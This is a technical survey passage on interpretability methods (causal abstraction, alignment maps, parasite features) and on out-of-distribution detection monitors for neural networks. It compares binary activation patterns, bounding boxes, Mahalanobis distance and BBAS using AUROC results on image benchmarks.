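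Earlier critics had described a special case, in which the discriminative direction has no effect on the output. Defenders replied that using such a direction isn't necessarily a mistake, because a genuine representation in one layer may lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. *Parasite Features* avoids this reply by defining the fault differently. Under its definition, the variable is spurious because the two directions have unrelated roles, even if the network uses both.

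### Limiting the map

Restricting maps to rotations still rules out lookup tables like the one for parity, and it ties the result more closely to what the network has learned. In the Pythia experiment, the IIA of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did. But linear maps sometimes scored above the model's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

The restriction has to be justified by a view of how networks store information. Assigning a variable to whole neurons assumes that neurons are the natural units, while a rotation assumes that variables lie along directions, which may cross many neurons. Comparing the IIA that each kind of map achieves is a poor way to choose between such views, because the most flexible map will nearly always score highest. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, which is named after this problem, leans towards reading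 the Pythia results as support for linear storage, but admits that it can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. It recommends choosing linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

Geiger and colleagues offer one such reason in their paper on computational explanation. Later layers can easily read information that lies along a direction, so a linear map is more likely to pick out something the network uses. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence do store variables this way, with a vector's direction encoding the symbol and its size encoding the symbol's position. *Parasite Features* cites growing evidence of non-linear storage in language models too. A linear map could miss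 such a variable, so a failed search with linear maps can't show that the variable is absent.

### Testing on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different lesson from it. They compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that under loose definitions of computation, almost any physical system counts as running almost any program. In Geiger and colleagues' view, a network implements an algorithm, in a minimal sense, whenever some map makes the interventions agree. Such a map would, at least in principle, let a researcher control the network's answers. But a true claim of this kind may explain very little, and a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new circumstances.

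Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. One explanation is that the child compares the items in each pair and then compares the results. If so, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, and failure would mean the explanation was too general. A network's alignment can be tested in a similar way. Geiger and colleagues point to experiments in which linear alignments helped to predict whether a model would handle altered versions of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency.

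Testing on new inputs reveals maps that have memorised their examples. The parity table has no entry for (0.3, 0.5), so the result of a swap with that input is undefined. In the Pythia experiment, the non-linear maps failed when tested on names that had not appeared in training.

However, the same maps did well on new texts with familiar names, so the result depends on how the new inputs differ from the old. Parasite features are harder to catch with new inputs. They passed tests on held-out examples, as one would expect, because both of their directions are real properties of the model. A direction that separates masculine from feminine subjects could work for nouns the map has never seen. To detect such a direction, researchers need other kinds of tests, such as deleting it or checking where ordinary inputs lie.

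### Checking every step

Another reply is to require more than swaps. This approach uses two functions from program analysis, where they link a program's exact states to a simplified description. An abstraction function translates a layer's activations into the values of the algorithm's variables, and a concretisation function translates those values back into activations. Axioms then require each step of the algorithm, not just its final answer, to stay close to what the corresponding part of the network computes. Whoever proposes an interpretation also has to supply evidence that it satisfies the axioms.

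For the toy network, an abstraction function could turn each activation vector into the class whose average vector is nearest. The concretisation function could turn class A back into its average, (0.40, 0.48), and class B into (0.01, 0.32). The first check is whether the class assigned to each vector matches the value that the algorithm computes at that point. The second is whether the network still gives the same answer when the average replaces the real vector. All nine inputs pass both checks. The second check is in one respect more demanding than a swap, because activations copied from a real input may carry information that the algorithm discards, while the average carries only what the algorithm retains.

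The researchers who proposed the axioms tested them on a small transformer trained to solve a satisfiability problem, which means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. They chose this problem because it is difficult but understood well enough that they could recognise a sensible algorithm. In their reconstruction, the network first identifies the formula's clauses and then evaluates the formula under the possible combinations of true and false. They presented evidence that this account satisfies the axioms.

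Step-by-step checks can distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. The checks are approximate, and their results depend on the inputs tested and on the two translating functions. In the toy network, a lookup table could translate every recorded vector into values of P and Q, and each pair of values back into some vector of the right class. The parity algorithm would then pass both checks. The translating functions therefore need limits, for the same reason that alignment maps do.

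## Which stored patterns best recognise unfamiliar inputs?

Designers of monitors disagree about whether to record normal activations as on-off patterns, ranges of values or probabilities. All three can be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs, so one can in principle compare them on that task.

### Novel inputs and wrong answers

A monitor can look for inputs unlike the training data or for inputs that the network gets wrong. Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, call the first kind out-of-distribution and the second out-of-model-scope. Suppose the extreme toy input (0.3, 0.9) really belongs to class A. A novelty detector should warn about it, but an error detector shouldn't, because the network's answer is right. If an input inside the class A box really belongs to class B, only the error detector should warn.

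Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the wrong answers they catch, because some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are harmful. Early tests of the 2018 Boolean monitor measured how well it detected errors on ordinary digits and signs, while those of the box monitor counted detections of both new classes and errors as successes.

### Two measures of a detector

Most recent detectors give each input a score and warn when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unfamiliar inputs but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs that trigger false alarms, for every possible threshold. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. It is the same measure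 as the AUC reported for the Markov chains.

For example, the nine toy inputs can serve as familiar inputs, and (3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.9) as unfamiliar ones. A simple detector might flag an input when the network's score s is close to 0, which indicates low confidence in the answer. But the two unfamiliar inputs score 0.36 and 0.69, farther from 0 than almost all the familiar ones. The detector correctly orders only one of the 18 pairs of a familiar and an unfamiliar input, so its AUROC is 0.06, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

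The second common measure is the false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95. If "unfamiliar" is the positive answer, researchers set the threshold to catch 95% of unfamiliar inputs and measure the share of familiar inputs that also cause a warning. Some instead treat "familiar" as the positive answer, setting the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs and measuring the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector misses. The two versions can give different figures for the same detector.

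A high AUROC means that a good threshold exists, but a designer may still fail to find it. Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds by maximising F1, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are correct. In 116 of 864 experiments, the chosen threshold rejected every test input.

### Correlations between neurons

A box can miss an unfamiliar input because it doesn't record correlations between values. The toy input (0, 0.5) produces the vector (0.40, 0.30). Both values lie within the ranges of the nine recorded vectors (0 to 0.52 for h1 and 0.27 to 0.51 for h2), so the box contains it. But every recorded vector with a high h1 also has a high h2, while this vector has a high h1 and a low h2.

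The Mahalanobis distance takes such correlations into account:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here h is the new activation vector, μ is the average of the recorded ones, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each neuron varies and how each pair varies together. For the nine toy vectors, h1 and h2 have a correlation of 0.90. In the new vector, h1 is about one standard deviation above its average and h2 is about one below. Neither value is unusual on its own, but together they put the new vector at a distance of 4.5 from the average, while no recorded vector is farther than 2.0.

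Separate boxes for the two classes would also flag this input, because its h2 is below class A's minimum of 0.45. But boxes can't follow a diagonal trend within a group as closely as the Mahalanobis distance can.

The standard Mahalanobis detector computes an average activation vector for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, then scores an input by its distance to the nearest average. These statistics take little storage, but they suit the data only if every class forms a cloud of roughly the same elliptical shape, which activation vectors in deep networks may not do.

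### Binary words on a graphics processor

Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, store each training image's on-off pattern in an array instead of a decision diagram. A graphics processor finds the stored pattern nearest to a new image's pattern, and the Hamming distance between the two is the score.

The method also covers convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at many positions in an image. Each filter produces a channel, which is a grid of values. The program keeps only the largest value in each channel and turns it into a 1 if it exceeds a threshold set at a chosen percentile. A layer with 512 channels therefore gives a word of 512 bits, or 64 bytes. Storage grows with the number of training images, and the words for 50,000 images take 3.2 MB for one such layer.

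Olber and colleagues justify using bits by proving that when a ReLU neuron is off for a training image, that image doesn't change the neuron's incoming weights. The proof shows which neurons' weights an image can change, but not that the size of the neurons' values is uninformative. Also, because the bits are set by a percentile threshold, a bit may not match whether the neuron is actually on or off.

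In the toy network, an input's distance from the recorded words depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 0, the input (3, 0.1) produces the recorded word 01, so its distance is 0. If each neuron's average value is the threshold instead, the recorded words are 11 and 00, and the same input produces 01, at distance 1 from both.

A program selects the layers and settings that work best on a set of unfamiliar images, then combines the layers by adding their scaled distances or by majority vote. The best detector for the image classifier VGG-16 used nine layers, while the detector with the highest AUROC for the classifier ResNet-50 used five.

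The 308 experiments covered seven data sets and always used different unfamiliar data for tuning and testing. The table gives the AUROC on VGG-16 for the proposed detector and two strong alternatives. ODIN adjusts the softmax scores and slightly alters the input to separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

| Familiar data | Binary words | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.9996 | 0.9999 | 0.9808 |
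| Fashion-MNIST | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.888 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.836 | 0.887 | 0.915 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.772 | 0.682 | 0.784 |
| STL-10 | 0.952 | 0.910 | 0.891 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.929 | 0.843 | 0.749 |
| All experiments | 0.914 | 0.884 | 0.865 |

Binary words had the best average but led on only two of the six data sets. On ResNet-50 they barely beat ODIN, by 0.8567 to 0.8561. Still, these results show that on-off patterns can compete on networks far larger than the 2018 monitor could handle.

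They are also fast, taking 8 milliseconds per image on VGG-16 and 15 on ResNet-50, including running the network. The Mahalanobis detector took 217 and 86 milliseconds, and a plain softmax threshold took 2 and 7.

The need for tuning is a more serious drawback. In the *Supplementary material for Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns* (2023), Olber and colleagues tested one layer of a network trained on clothing pictures. Raising the percentile from 30 to 90 lowered the accuracy of detecting digits from 83% to 64%, but raised it for random noise from 67% to 79%. A designer who doesn't know what kind of unfamiliar input to expect can't be sure which percentile to choose.

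### Boxes with a graded score

*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, from March 2026, replaces the box monitor's yes-or-no result with a score. The method, BBAS, has two versions. One counts how many bounds a vector breaks, and the other adds up how far the vector lies outside them. Both take the lowest score across the predicted class's boxes.

BBAS applies the bounds to neurons' weighted sums before ReLU. For the ordinary toy input (0.3, 0.5), only h2 is outside the class A box, by 0.06, so the count is 1 and the distance 0.06. For (0.3, 0.9), both neurons are outside, and the distance is 0.14 + 0.12 = 0.26. For (3, 0.1), the count is again 2 but the distance is 1.27. A threshold on distance of, say, 0.1 would accept the first input and reject the other two. (BBAS also rescales the vectors, which this example leaves out.)

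A score that depends on one class may be misleading when the network is unsure of the class. An aggregated version calculates the score for every class, weights each by its softmax probability and adds the results. For (0.3, 0.5), classes A and B have probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47, and the distances to their boxes are 0.06 and 0.30, so the aggregated distance is 0.53 × 0.06 + 0.47 × 0.30 = 0.17.

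For images, BBAS monitors the layer just before the output and the last two convolutional layers, or only the last convolutional layer for ImageNet, a large photo dataset. For each channel, it records the lowest and highest values and the fraction of positions where the channel is on. It groups images by these fractions before drawing the boxes, so on-off information determines which images share a box.

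The developers tested BBAS on OpenOOD, a public benchmark that divides unfamiliar images into "near" and "far". For CIFAR-10, the far images include digits and textures, and the near images are photographs of other objects. The table shows AUROC in percent for the aggregated distance and four other methods, all on ResNet classifiers. The nearest-neighbour detector compares an input with stored training vectors, and SCALE rescales an input's activations before the network computes its output.

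| Familiar data | Unfamiliar images | BBAS | Softmax | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | SCALE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 95.1 | 90.7 | 89.7 | 93.0 | 86.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 90.8 | 88.0 | 84.2 | 90.6 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 87.6 | 77.8 | 69.4 | 82.4 | 81.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 80.3 | 58.7 | 80.2 | 81.0 |
| ImageNet-200 | Far | 95.1 | 90.1 | 74.7 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
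| ImageNet-200 | Near | 84.1 | 83.3 | 61.9 | 81.6 | 84.8 |
| ImageNet-1K | Far | 95.1 | 85.2 | 74.3 | 90.2 | 96.5 |
| ImageNet-1K | Near | 77.9 | 76.0 | 55.4 | 71.1 | 81.4 |

BBAS beat the Mahalanobis detector in every comparison, usually by a wide margin, so boxes can outperform a method that records correlations. Its lead over softmax, which needs no stored record, was larger on far images than on near ones, and it disappeared on near images for CIFAR-100. False alarms also remain a problem, since a threshold that catches 95% of near images on ImageNet-1K would reject 68% of familiar ones.

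BBAS took 60 seconds to build its record for CIFAR-100, including 46 seconds to run the network, 14 to cluster and less than 0.1 to draw the boxes. Scoring the whole test set took 0.8 seconds, after 4 seconds to run the network. For each class, BBAS draws about as many boxes as the square root of the number of training images, which gives 22 boxes for the 500 images in each CIFAR-100 class. With two bounds per box, it stores at most 4,400 numbers for each monitored value, compared with 50,000 if it kept every training vector.

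Unlike the binary-word detector, BBAS used no unfamiliar images for tuning, because its developers found that most settings made little difference.

### How the network changes the ranking

The best detector on one network may be mediocre on another. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on four image data sets in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They used VGG-13 networks trained from scratch by three methods, and vision transformers fine-tuned from existing models. They sorted the unfamiliar images into near, middle and far groups, and separately tested how well each score found wrong answers on familiar images. The table shows which kinds of score did best.

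| Task | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on familiar images | Softmax probabilities | Softmax probabilities |
| Near images | Raw output scores | No single kind |
| Middle images | Geometry of activation vectors, and raw output scores | Error in reconstructing the vector from the data's main patterns |
| Far images | Geometry of activation vectors | Mostly the part of the vector outside the data's main directions |

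Stored activations were therefore most useful for detecting novel inputs, while the network's probabilities were better for detecting ordinary mistakes. When VGG-13 was trained with a method that lets the network abstain for a fixed reward, the Mahalanobis distance was among the best methods on far images, though it rarely was otherwise. Rescaling the activation vectors to a standard length improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 but only 61% on transformers.

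Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier link these changes to how tightly each class's activation vectors gather around their average. They trained a program on VGG-13 networks to recommend detectors from eight such measurements, without any unfamiliar images. When tested on ResNet-18, the program reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80% compared with always using the best single detector.

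However, the program recommended about eight detectors at a time, and the test counted only the best of them. Random lists of the same length achieved 54% to 81% of the program's improvement. On transformers and a set of ImageNet models, random lists did about as well as the program's lists.

### The missing comparison

No published test appears to compare Boolean, box and probabilistic records directly. Olber and colleagues tested no box monitor, the BBAS experiments included no binary words, and the 2025 comparison of 22 scores included neither. The Bayesian network over hidden features was proposed as a way to flag outliers, but its developers didn't test that use.

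Two studies come closer. Dang and colleagues apply both the original box monitor, with three boxes, and the Mahalanobis distance to the same layer, but they study how to choose the threshold and aim to catch wrong answers. *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024) provides a library of 19 monitors, including boxes and one that fits a bell curve to each neuron's values. The library has no binary-word monitor, and the paper's main ranking omits boxes because a box monitor has no single threshold from which to calculate an AUROC.

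They also tuned the box and bell-curve monitors to detect photographs given to a network trained on digits. The bell-curve monitor caught more photographs but accepted only about 70% of the familiar digits, fewer than the box monitor did. It could have caught more because its settings were stricter, rather than because it stores a better kind of record.

A fair test would use the same activation vectors from the same layers for all three records. Each record would need a graded score, such as the Hamming distance to the nearest word, the distance outside the nearest box, or how improbable the new vector is. Researchers could then compare AUROC, detection rates at the same false-alarm rate, memory use and running time.

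The test would also need several networks, training methods and kinds of unfamiliar input, with other kinds set aside for tuning. In Azeem and colleagues' ranking, a detector called GradNorm had the highest AUROC on noisy digits, 0.89, but about 0 on digits with inverted colours, meaning it ranked nearly all of them as less suspicious than ordinary digits. Cheng and colleagues criticise their own 2023 tutorial for using clothing pictures as the only unfamiliar inputs. Wrong answers on familiar inputs would need a separate result.

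An experiment in BBAS built boxes from one kind of channel measurement at a time, which gives a hint of how on-off information compares with lowest and highest values. On far images for CIFAR-10, the fraction of positions where a channel is on gave an AUROC of 95.8%, against 94.3% for lowest values and 93.3% for highest. On near images for CIFAR-100, the fraction gave only 72.1%, against 77.9% for lowest values and 75.8% for highest. On-off information was thus better for very different images and worse for similar ones, though the other two tests showed little difference. A fraction carries more detail than a single bit, so a true binary record might do worse.
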